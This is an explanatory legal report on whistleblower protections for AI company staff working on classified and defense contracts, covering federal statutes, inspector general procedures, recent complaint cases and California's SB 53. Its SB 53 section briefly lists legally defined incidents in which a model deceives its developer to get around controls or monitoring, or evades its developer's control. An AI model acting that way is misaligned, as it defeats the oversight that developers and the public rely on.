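1. Within 90 days after the agency issues notice of the decision, the employee appeals inside the agency (the contracting agency, for a company employee). The agency may extend the time if the employee had no notice or could not act for reasons beyond their control.
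2. An inspector general gathers the facts and reports to the agency head, normally within 180 days.
3. If the disclosure was a contributing factor in the decision, the agency must find a violation, unless it shows by a preponderance of the evidence that it would have done the same anyway.
4. After a violation, the agency must return the employee, as nearly as practicable, to their earlier position. It may add back pay, travel expenses and compensatory damages of up to $300,000.
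5. An employee who loses has 60 days to appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, who must notify the congressional intelligence committees of the outcome.

The third step is less favorable to the employee than it looks, because the decision maker must give "the utmost deference" to the agency's own assessment of the threat to national security when weighing its defense. An official who can point to a late travel report or a careless email has a fair chance of meeting that test, even if nobody would have looked for either without the complaint.

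Long suspensions are a further problem for company staff. An employee cannot appeal a clearance suspension of up to a year that the agency imposes while it investigates, and the agency head can extend the suspension by certifying that this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. The statute told the executive branch to let employees keep "their government employment status", where practicable, while a challenge is pending. Company employees have no such status, and nothing in the section requires the company to keep paying someone who cannot enter the building where the work is done.

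### The external review panel

PPD-19 also lets people who have exhausted their agency's own procedure ask the IC IG for an external review. The IC IG decides whether to grant one and, if so, chairs a panel of three inspectors general. The other two come from a list that includes the inspectors general of the Defense Department, the Justice Department and the CIA. The inspector general who handled the original complaint may not sit on the panel.

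The directive gives the panel 180 days to decide, and the panel may do so on the file alone, without hearing witnesses. If it finds a reprisal, it can recommend that the agency head restore the employee or reconsider their access to classified information. The agency head must consider the recommendation carefully and report within 90 days what they have done. If the agency head does not report, the Director of National Intelligence informs the president.

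In December 2019, Congress gave the panel a statutory basis, in section 3236 of title 50, for claims under section 3234. The panel's findings are still only recommendations. It helps employees mainly because officials outside the agency review the case, while an inspector general who depends on the agency head may be slow to conclude that the agency retaliated.

The panel is also less useful to a company employee because it makes its recommendations to an agency head, who can restore access but does not assign the company's staff. An agency can press a company it pays, and most companies would listen, but that pressure is not a legal remedy.

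### Why courts leave clearance decisions alone

The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) is the main reason an employee cannot simply ask a judge to restore a clearance. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine refit base in Washington State where every job required a clearance. The Navy denied him one because of past criminal convictions and a drinking problem, and then removed him from his job. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, and the Supreme Court had to decide whether the board could find that the Navy was wrong to deny him the clearance.

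The Court held, 5 to 3, that it could not. Justice Blackmun wrote that the president's authority to control national security information comes from his constitutional role as commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress. A clearance is also a prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets in the future, possibly under pressure that has not yet arisen, and the Court thought outsiders were poorly placed to second-guess it. The standards also conflicted. Officials grant a clearance only when doing so is clearly consistent with national security, so they resolve doubts against the applicant. The board would have required the Navy to prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence, which would resolve some of those doubts in the applicant's favor.

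The board could still check whether the Navy had denied the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether a transfer to a nonsensitive job was feasible. Courts have since applied the same limit on review to other claims, including many that an agency revoked a clearance out of discrimination or retaliation, because a judge usually cannot decide whether the stated security reason was a pretext without deciding whether that reason was a good one.

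The judicial reluctance described in *Egan* applied "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress could have provided otherwise for whistleblowers in section 3341(j), but the section does not permit judicial review of the agency's action or of the appeal to the Director of National Intelligence, and it does not create a private suit over the merits of a clearance decision.

Courts do sometimes review the procedure used to revoke a clearance. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), an aeronautical engineer and executive at a defense contractor lost his job after the government revoked his clearance based on statements from informants he never got to question. The Supreme Court ruled for him because neither the president nor Congress had authorized such a procedure. President Eisenhower then issued an order, still in force, that gives contractors' staff a chance to answer the reasons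 for a denial, normally at a hearing. That hearing is about whether the person is a security risk, so an engineer who believes she lost her clearance in reprisal may need to contest the security case there and bring the reprisal appeal separately.

Judges have been more willing to hear claims that an agency violated the Constitution, though appeals courts have disagreed over how much review *Egan* allows. An employee who brings such a claim can expect the government to argue first that the court cannot hear the case.

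### Ordinary defense contracts

Section 4701 of title 10 gives contractors' employees considerably more protection. Under the August 2025 print of the U.S. Code, a Defense Department contractor or subcontractor may not discharge, demote or otherwise discriminate against an employee for reporting gross mismanagement or gross waste on a department contract, an abuse of authority or violation of law related to one, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Unlike section 3234, it covers mismanagement only if it is gross.

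The list of recipients is wider outside the company but narrower inside it. It includes any member of Congress, representatives of congressional committees, inspectors general, the Government Accountability Office (which audits federal spending for Congress), the officials who oversee the contract, the Justice Department and other law enforcement agencies, and a court or grand jury. Inside the company, it includes only people responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct. A compliance officer qualifies, but an engineer's team leader may not, so an employee who tells only her immediate boss could have less protection on a defense contract than on an intelligence one.

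An employee has three years to complain to the Defense Department's inspector general, who must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, fails to allege a prohibited reprisal, or has already been before another tribunal. The inspector general has 180 days to investigate, plus up to 180 more if the employee agrees. The agency head then has 30 days to order or deny relief, which can include reinstatement with back pay, other compensatory damages, and the employee's legal costs. If the company ignores an order, the agency must sue in federal court to enforce it.

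If the agency head denies relief, or has issued no order 210 days after the complaint, the employee can sue the company in federal district court within two years. The court decides the case afresh, and either side can demand a jury. The burden of proof comes from the law on federal employees. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the company's decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. That standard is higher than the preponderance of the evidence an agency must meet in a clearance appeal, and it involves no deference to the employer.

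No agreement or condition of employment can waive these rights. A January 2021 law also bars the department from awarding procurement contracts to companies that use internal confidentiality agreements to stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the department's designated investigators. An AI company that makes departing staff sign broad nondisclosure terms has reason to check those terms before bidding on a contract.

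Section 4712 of title 41 sets nearly identical rules for federal contracts and grants generally. Employees file complaints with the inspector general of the agency concerned. Congress began it as a four-year pilot in 2013 and made it permanent in 2016. An employee whose company tests models under a contract with a civilian department would normally turn to this law for protection.

#### Classified information and intelligence work

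Section 4712 gives no right to disclose classified information "not otherwise provided by law", and a 2013 statute applies the same limit to section 4701. The Defense Department's supplement to the federal procurement rules has repeated this limit. Members of Congress are on the list of recipients, but that does not authorize every member to receive classified information. An engineer can tell her senator that her company ignored a serious test failure on a defense contract, if that fact is unclassified. If she attaches the classified test report, she risks prosecution and probably loses the protection.

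Both sections also exclude every element of the intelligence community. They don't protect a disclosure by an intelligence contractor's employee if the disclosure relates to an intelligence element's activity or if the employee learned of the problem while working for an intelligence element. Because the contractor exclusion depends on the particular disclosure, an engineer whose company serves both the NSA and the Army can still use section 4701 for a problem she found on the Army's project, as long as it doesn't relate to an intelligence agency's activity.

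#### Agreements that may not be contracts

It is unclear how section 4701 applies to AI companies, because the Defense Department does not always buy from them through ordinary contracts. When it announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, it described the deal as an "other transaction" agreement for a prototype. Congress created these agreements to let the department deal with technology companies outside most procurement rules, and they are legally distinct from procurement contracts, grants and cooperative agreements.

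Section 4701 protects the employees of "a person awarded a contract" and does not mention other transactions. A company working under an other transaction could argue that its agreement is not a contract under the statute. An employee could answer that the agreement is an enforceable bargain for paid work, and that Congress wanted to protect people who report dangers in such work. The employee has the stronger argument about the statute's purpose, though the company's argument from the text is reasonable. Employees on such a project would benefit from finding out whether their company's agreement includes whistleblower terms.

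### The Energy Department's rule on classified disclosures

One older program protects contractors' employees specifically when the information they disclose is classified. Congress created it in 1999 for people engaged in the Energy Department's defense activities, which include building and maintaining nuclear weapons. In December 2025 Congress moved it from 50 U.S.C. § 2702 to section 6242 of title 10, without changing the substance of its text, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Whistleblower protection program*. It might cover an AI company's staff if the company has a contract with the department to test whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon.

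The program specifies who may receive which secrets more carefully than the defense contractor laws do. An employee may go to a member of the congressional committee with primary oversight of the agency concerned, or to a staff member of that committee who holds the right clearance. The other permitted recipients are the department's inspector general, the FBI, and any government office that the energy secretary has designated for that type of information. The employee must get help from the inspector general before making the disclosure, and must follow the department's security procedures. The Department of Energy's *Security Requirements for Protected Disclosures Under Section 3164* first set out those procedures for federal and contractor staff.

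This law protects disclosures on a narrower range of subjects than the other laws do. The employee needs "direct and specific evidence" of a violation of law or federal regulation, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a false statement to Congress on a material fact. The list does not include danger to public health or safety, so an engineer who discovers that a model gives dangerously good answers about weapon design would have to connect that discovery to a violation of law or regulation or to gross mismanagement.

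Complaints of reprisal go to the Department of Energy's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which investigates any that are not frivolous. If the energy secretary finds a reprisal, the secretary must order the company to undo it, and may sue a company that refuses. The section does not give the employee a right to sue. The 1999 program operates independently of other whistleblower laws. The department also runs an older protection program for contractors' employees in general, under part 708 of its regulations.

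### The engineer who keeps her clearance

A reassignment is harder to fight than a firing, because the company can present it as ordinary management. Suppose an AI company supplies a model that labels objects in classified aerial photographs. A cleared engineer finds that in low light the model marks unexploded bombs as scrap metal, which could kill people who rely on maps made from its labels. She reports the flaw through a secure system to the Defense Department's inspector general. A month later the company moves her to a team that builds a customer service chatbot. Her title, salary and clearance stay the same, but she no longer has a need to know about the bomb maps.

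If the customer is the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, section 3234 applies. The agency is one of the six named in the section, the inspector general is a permitted recipient, and the report concerns an apparent danger to public safety. The section also covers her move, because it lists "reassignment" as a personnel action. She would still have to show that the company moved her because of the report. Section 4701 does not apply, since she found the flaw while working for an intelligence agency.

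She would have trouble getting a remedy. She can complain to an inspector general and, after exhausting the agency's process, ask the IC IG for an external panel. Even if she persuades them all, they can only recommend action to the head of an agency that does not employ her, and section 3234 gives her no right to sue the company. Section 3341(j) provides for deadlines and damages, but it probably does not help her either, because it restrains only officials, and it was the company that moved her. To use it, she would need evidence that someone at the agency removed her from the access list in retaliation.

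If the customer is an Army command that clears old firing ranges, her position is much stronger. Section 4701 covers her, the inspector general is again a permitted recipient, and she can reach a jury if the department denies relief or does not act in time. She will have more trouble showing that the company "otherwise discriminated" against her, because section 4701 does not list reassignment. The company will point to her unchanged salary, but she can cite *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a railroad worker whose employer moved her from operating a forklift to harder track work after she complained of sex discrimination. That case arose under a different statute, and the new work was dirtier and more arduous. A move from a classified safety project to a chatbot would be a closer case, though the loss of specialized work and of prospects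 in that field could help her.

*Egan* should not defeat this suit, because no agency has made a clearance decision against her and the court would be judging a company's staffing choice. It could become relevant if the agency later withdrew her access and the company relied on that as its reason. The government could also complicate the trial by asserting the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would harm national security. A reinstatement order could return her to the project only if the Army still agreed that she needed access.

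If her contract were with one of the Army's own intelligence units, she could be without the protection of either law. Those units belong to the intelligence community, so section 4701 excludes what she learned while working for them. They are not among the six agencies named in section 3234, so that section protects her only if the president has designated the unit. Section 3341(j) would still forbid officials to cancel her clearance over the report, but it would not stop the company from moving her to the chatbot.

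## How have the classified channels worked in practice?

The public record is short, and much of it concerns delay. In the two best-known cases, from 2019 and 2025, a complaint stalled with the Director of National Intelligence when, under the law, it was supposed to move within weeks. The IC IG's office received seven urgent-concern complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and had sent none of them to Congress by the end of March. None of the complaints the office described involved an AI system.

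### The complaint about Tulsi Gabbard

In spring 2025 an employee of a US intelligence agency complained to the IC IG about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence. Christopher Fox, who became IC IG that October, summarized the two allegations in a letter to the intelligence committees. The first was that someone had restricted the distribution of a highly classified intelligence report "for political purposes". The second was that an intelligence agency's legal office had failed, also for political reasons, to report a potential crime to the Justice Department.

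The report drew on an NSA intercept of a phone call in which two foreign nationals discussed someone close to President Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, told CBS his client alleges that Gabbard took a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and told the NSA to send the details only to her. Gabbard denies wrongdoing.

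Most of the dates come from Fox's letter and from Whistleblower Aid (2026), the nonprofit that represents the employee, and the two accounts largely agree.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-April 2025 | The employee files a one-page complaint |
| May 21 | The employee completes the complaint with evidence that investigators requested |
| June 4 | Acting IC IG Tamara Johnson decides that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true, but cannot tell whether they appear credible |
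| June 6 | The employee asks for directions on contacting the committees |
| June 9 | After receiving new evidence, Johnson finds the first allegation not credible and still cannot assess the second |
| December 4 | Fox raises the missing directions with Gabbard in person |
| January 30, 2026 | Gabbard approves delivery of the complaint |
| February 2 | Fox takes it to congressional leaders |

The IC IG's office counted its 14 days from May 21, about five weeks after the employee first came forward. It met that deadline and treated Johnson's inability to judge credibility as enough to let the employee approach the committees directly. But the employee first needed directions from Gabbard on how to do so securely. The office passed on the request the same day and repeated it at least monthly. Gabbard gave approval 238 days after the first request.

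The employee did not learn of Johnson's June 9 decision until Fox's letter appeared in February, according to Whistleblower Aid. Gabbard and her supporters have since said that two inspectors general found the complaint not credible. That is true of the first allegation, but Johnson never reached a conclusion on the second.

### Each side's explanation of the delay

CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress* (2026) reported the causes listed in Fox's letter. Legal officials in Gabbard's office needed clearance to see the complaint, and its classification was complex. A 43-day government shutdown began on October 1, and the office changed general counsels. The new general counsel, Jack Dever, could not view the complaint until December 1. When he and Fox met Gabbard three days later, she said that Dever's predecessor had never told her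 she needed to give directions. Dever then said that the White House Counsel was reviewing the complaint for a possible claim of executive privilege, the president's asserted power to withhold certain communications from Congress.

The shutdown accounts for less than a fifth of the 238 days and none of the first four months. The letter attributes those months mainly to the clearance problem, which could also arise with a complaint about an AI model in a tightly restricted program.

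Gabbard called the accusation that she had blocked the complaint a "blatant lie". She argued that the 21-day limit applies only to complaints that an inspector general finds both urgent and apparently credible, Martina reported for Reuters in *Gabbard rejects claims she withheld whistleblower complaint from Congress*. She also said she took "immediate action" after the December meeting, though the approval came eight weeks later. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the law required her to deliver the complaint within 21 days.

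Gabbard's reading matches the flowchart that the IC IG's office publishes, in which only credible complaints go to the director. Warner can point to the statute's 2001 wording, which covers every complaint if read literally. Whoever is right about the 21 days, the law required Gabbard to answer the employee's request for directions, even if the complaint was found not credible. Dever noted that the statute sets no deadline for answering. Whistleblower Aid conceded that he might be "technically correct" but argued that no reasonable person would read the duty as open-ended.

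In May 2025 Gabbard placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, inside the IC IG's office while he continued to report to her. Her press secretary said he was there as part of the transition team and had found evidence of politicization. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, suggested that Kirk's placement might explain the delay, but it offered no evidence that he handled the complaint. The foundation also claimed that newspaper articles forced the disclosure, but according to Fox's dates, Gabbard gave her approval three days before the Wall Street Journal broke the story. Lawmakers were already pressing her by then, and Warner spoke of six months of negotiation.

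The second appointee was Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, whom the Senate confirmed 51 to 47 on party lines. He wrote that he would probably not have considered the complaint an urgent concern. The Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the employee could only speculate about why Gabbard had limited the report's distribution. He still honored Johnson's decision. If the employee had filed six months later, the complaint would probably have gone no further than Fox.

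### What Congress got to see

Fox delivered the complaint to the Gang of Eight, which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. Some members read it on the evening of February 2 and others over the following days. They had to return it after reading and could not take notes. The statute directs complaints to the two committees, but their other members did not receive this one. Fox explained that the intelligence was the most sensitive his office had ever handled in an urgent-concern complaint, and that the agency would ordinarily brief the Gang of Eight on it orally.

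Members then asked for the intelligence report behind the complaint, but Gabbard's office refused to provide an unredacted copy, citing executive privilege. In a February 24 letter published by Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), Warner and Representative Jim Himes, his counterpart on the House committee, called the privilege claim unprecedented for this type of report and asked whether the president himself had made the claim. The copy of the complaint they had read was also heavily redacted, and Warner said this prevented him from judging the complaint's credibility. Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House committee, reviewed the complaint and agreed with Johnson that it was not credible.

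The employee had still received no directions for speaking to the committees, according to the same letter. AP's *Gabbard’s office warns attorney against sharing classified complaint with Congress* (2026) reported that earlier that month Gabbard's lawyers had warned Bakaj against briefing lawmakers, saying that he or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified material. Whistleblower Aid threatened to sue for the directions, but it would first have to overcome the statute's bar on judicial review. The duty to give directions belongs to the office of director, so it passes to Gabbard's successor. *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (Lillis, 2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump nominated Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, to replace her.

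The two sides also dispute how the complaint became so hard to handle. Dever blamed the employee for putting highly classified intelligence on the intake form. Whistleblower Aid replied that the form contained none, and that the employee added the evidence later because investigators asked for it and explained how to submit it. An AI engineer could face the same difficulty, because the test logs that make a complaint credible may also restrict it to eight members of Congress.

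### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The earlier case moved faster. On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president. Congress received it on September 25, after officials had disputed whether it was an urgent concern. During the dispute, Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community inspector general, wrote to the House Intelligence Committee on September 9 that the complaint existed, which gave the committee something specific to demand. The House impeached Trump that December, the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and Trump removed Atkinson two months later.

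Gabbard's office reopened the case on April 13, 2026 with a release titled *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (ODNI, 2026). The office accused Atkinson of exceeding his authority and relying on politically biased witnesses. According to the release, he interviewed four people, none of whom had firsthand knowledge of the call, and he never asked for the transcript. The office also said the employee had contacted Democratic staff on the House committee before filing and did not tell investigators this when they asked who else knew.

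Some of these criticisms hold Atkinson to a higher standard than the law set. He had 14 days to decide whether the complaint appeared credible, and the release itself quotes his testimony to the committee that he had not investigated whether the alleged acts took place. The White House published its own record of the call in September 2019, so Congress did not have to rely on secondhand accounts of it. Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern. The criticism that the employee did not disclose the contact with committee staff is fairer, because the omission kept investigators from weighing a fact relevant to possible bias.

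The release did not name the employee, but it described their party registration and past work with Joe Biden. Anyone now considering a complaint can see that a director may publish details from their interviews years later.

### Urgent-concern complaints since 2021

Few people use the procedure. In Fox's *Statement for the Record* (2026), prepared for a closed hearing of the House Intelligence Committee in June, he reported 52 urgent-concern complaints over five fiscal years, or about ten a year. He did not report how many reached Congress. For the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) gives these outcomes:

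| Outcome | Complaints | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Not an urgent concern | 3 | Alleged order to collect intelligence on Americans; alleged abuse of authority; mishandled employment-discrimination case |
| Complainant not eligible | 2 | Contractor's sale of products derived from Top Secret information; refusal to convene an external review panel |
| Complainant withdrew the intent to go to Congress | 1 | Alleged misuse of intelligence functions |
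| Still open | 1 | Not described |
| Sent to the director or Congress | 0 | |

The Gabbard complaint is not in this table, because the office received it in an earlier period.

One ineligible complainant alleged that a defense contractor had used Top Secret information to make supposedly unclassified products and sold them to foreign militaries. The complainant's employer did not count as a contractor to an intelligence agency, so the IC IG could not apply the procedure, however serious the allegation. The office referred the matter to the Defense Department IG and two law enforcement agencies. An AI company's employee could easily face the same outcome, for example if they work only for an ordinary military command.

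The office rejected the abuse-of-authority complaint partly because the complainant had no firsthand knowledge of officials' intent. An engineer who alleges that officials deployed a faulty model for an improper reason may face the same objection. A complaint that the model fails a test that investigators can repeat depends less on anyone's motives. More evidence in the abuse case arrived after the 14 days ended, and the office said it might pursue the matter under its broader powers.

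The report also partly answers a question the statute leaves open, which is what happens to a complaint that is not urgent. In the office's flowchart, the procedure ends for such a complaint. The director forwards an urgent complaint to Congress if it appears credible. If it does not, the complainant may still submit it to the committees under the director's security guidance.

### Reprisal cases

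The IC IG's office completed six reprisal investigations in the same half year. It partially substantiated one and did not substantiate the other five. In one of the five, a contractor's employee alleged that two officials in the Director of National Intelligence's office had revoked the employee's access to computer systems and recommended that the prime contractor end their contract. The case number suggests that the investigation began in fiscal year 2023.

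People whose own agencies had rejected their reprisal claims made five new requests for an external review panel. The office closed three requests and was still evaluating 28 at the end of March. It does not report how many of the requests came from contractors' staff or whether any panel recommended a remedy, so the figures show a backlog but not how often employees win. In February 2026 the office moved the program from its investigators to its lawyers.

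These low substantiation rates could mean that many claims were weak, that investigators could not get the evidence, or that agencies gave plausible reasons for what they did. The figures do not cover ordinary defense contracts, where reprisal complaints go to the Defense Department IG.

### What the IC IG says is wrong

The law entitles the IC IG to direct access to all the information it needs, regardless of classification. But according to the semiannual report, the office has no technical access to most records outside the Director of National Intelligence's own organization. It relies on the agencies to supply them, sometimes through units led by the people under investigation. The office reported "substantive delays" in obtaining information and warned that these would probably continue to affect urgent-concern cases.

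Fox described one such case to the House committee. In January 2026 he received a complaint about how an intelligence agency had investigated staff of the director's office after a leak. He asked the agency's components, including its inspector general, for their records. That inspector general's office replied that it knew of no documents matching the request, although it had begun its own review of the matter eight days earlier. Fox said he had to decide on the fourteenth day without being confident that his team had the evidence it needed. If a complaint concerned an AI model on a classified network, his investigators would also depend on the agency for the model's logs and test results.

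The office also lacks a reliable count of complaints filed elsewhere. In 2019 Congress required a system to notify the IC IG when other inspectors general receive whistleblower complaints about programs under the director's jurisdiction. More than six years later, the system consists of reports that staff compile by hand from what the office calls "the few participating" inspectors general. As a result, the IC IG cannot tell whether employees at several agencies have reported the same problem. If an AI company supplied a faulty model to three agencies and an engineer at each one complained, perhaps no one would connect the complaints.

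Fox's office has asked Congress for authority to employ criminal investigators, power to set binding rules when several inspectors general share a case, and money or authorization for an automated notification system. To support the first request, Fox cited a contractor who had searched 159 people's security files without authorization. His office waited 16 months to coordinate with the FBI before interviewing the contractor, whose removal took another 15 months. PolicySoup's bill tracker lists *H.R. 9209* (2026), a bill on law enforcement authority introduced on June 9, as in committee.

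Fox has an obvious interest in gaining power for his office, but the delays he describes are specific enough for Congress to check. The changes could help in cases like the one from January, but they would have done little for the Gabbard complaint, where the office already had the evidence and was waiting for directions from the director. His prepared statement does not mention that case, and the requests in the semiannual report do not include a deadline for those directions.

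### Pressure on inspectors general

Employees also need to trust that inspectors general are independent. According to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026), President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them. In 2025, his administration also held back funds from the council that coordinates their work. In *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025), advocacy groups and lawmakers from both parties predicted that the administration's moves would discourage whistleblowing.

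The IC IG's hotline figures do not yet show a fall in complaints. The office logged 318 in the six months to March 2026, compared with 169 and 247 in the two halves of the previous fiscal year. But 101 of the 318 came from the general public, 111 from the director's own organization, 17 from the NSA and 14 from the CIA. The breakdown does not separate contractors' staff from government employees, so it cannot show whether contractors' staff have become more reluctant to report.

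An employee who thinks an inspector general has mishandled a case can complain to the Integrity Committee, which investigates inspectors general and their senior staff. That committee also has problems with delay. According to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), the Government Accountability Office found in 2026 that the Integrity Committee regularly failed to send Congress the updates the law requires when an investigation lasts more than 150 days.

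### No known case about an AI system

The 2019 complaint concerned a phone call, and the 2025 complaint concerned an intercepted conversation. None of the six complaints summarized in the IC IG's latest report mentions AI. The office has addressed AI through its audit work. It says its discussions with Congress about the use of AI in the director's organization led to several provisions in the intelligence act for fiscal year 2026.

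A complaint about AI could exist without appearing in any of these records. The IC IG publishes only brief summaries, has not described the complaint still open, and does not hear about many complaints filed with other inspectors general. An engineer who reports a dangerous model today therefore has no published decision on whether a model's errors count as a "serious or flagrant" problem in an intelligence activity.

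## What does California's SB 53 protect, and does it reach classified work?

SB 53 bars companies that train the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the Act, to a federal authority, California's attorney general or particular people inside the company. The Act does not mention classified information. It probably protects an employee who takes a classified report to an inspector general, if the danger is of a kind the Act lists and does not come from lawful federal government activity. It offers no safe way to take classified details to state officials.

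### Why AI employees asked for new protection

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ramana Kumar, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because those laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They also wrote that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to act.

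The signatories asked AI companies to give up agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to set up an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for a culture of open criticism and a promise not to punish people who share confidential information publicly after other processes have failed. They were concerned with company secrets and did not discuss classified government information.

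A month earlier, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper had described an OpenAI exit agreement that barred former employees from criticizing the company for life, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused with nearly $2 million at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

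OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on May 23, 2024, OpenAI released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms but kept the terms that bound both sides.

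Another alleged term, which matters more for classified work, required employees to get OpenAI's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. In July 2024 ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* attributes the allegation to the complainants. Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman on August 1, 2024 to ask how many requests for consent OpenAI had received since 2023 and whether it had allowed the disclosures. Federal officials are often the only outsiders who can lawfully hear a report about a classified project, so such a rule would let the company block the employee's only lawful way to report outside the company.

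### How the bill became narrower

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, with a "very light-touch approach" that relied on transparency.

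The whistleblower provisions also became narrower in the legislature. An earlier draft (LegiPlex, 2025) protected "an employee" of a developer, but the final text protects only a "covered employee". Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

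### Which companies the Act covers

The whistleblower rules, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of California's Labor Code, bind only frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes computing used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates' revenue.

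LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted two publicly known frontier developers on January 26, 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as large. The list is probably too short now. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, whose revenue is in the billions, so it very likely passes the $500 million revenue test too. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, which also have agreements covering the Pentagon's classified networks, train their own models and easily exceed that threshold, so their status depends only on computing power.

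Outsiders can't confirm which developers SB 53 covers, because the law does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used. Employees can look for a notice of their rights, which a frontier developer must either post in the workplace or send to covered employees every year for them to acknowledge. A company that provides this notice has accepted that the law applies to it, but a missing notice doesn't prove that the law doesn't apply.

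A company that only hosts another developer's model, or builds software around it, is not a frontier developer, so SB 53 leaves out many firms that do classified AI work. If a data-analysis contractor connects OpenAI's model to an Army database, OpenAI's safety staff may have rights under SB 53. The contractor's engineers have none under the Act, even though they may see more of what goes wrong.

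### Which employees it covers

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Labor Code lists four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
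- the developer or user loses control of a model, and death or injury follows;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

LawAI points out that SB 53's definition of a covered employee could include a large share of a company's staff or only a few. A broad reading would include an information security engineer who works to prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow one would include only the team responsible for catastrophic risks. This matters for classified projects because companies often staff them with deployment engineers and account managers whose job descriptions don't mention safety. An engineer who monitors the model's behavior for the government customer has a good argument that she is "managing" the risk, but the colleague who installed the model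 would have more trouble making that argument.

The definition also leaves out independent contractors, consultants and outside auditors, an omission Luskin (2025) criticizes in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*. LawAI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee.

### What a covered employee may report

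SB 53 protects reports on two subjects. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of them, so she is still protected if she makes a reasonable mistake.

The law's more novel protection covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

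Those three categories exclude many harms. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes an engineer who finds that an AI system running a regional power grid could overload transformers and cause over $1 billion in damage, and it treats her internal report as protected. The damage is large enough to qualify, but a model that makes bad decisions is not attacking anything, committing a crime or evading control. A company could argue that her report falls outside the definition, and a court might agree. The same problem would arise with a military planning tool that sends a convoy down the wrong road.

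The Act also protects reports of violations of its transparency rules. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from its own internal use. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties give employees more to report, because a developer's failure to meet one of them is easier to prove than a danger to 50 people.

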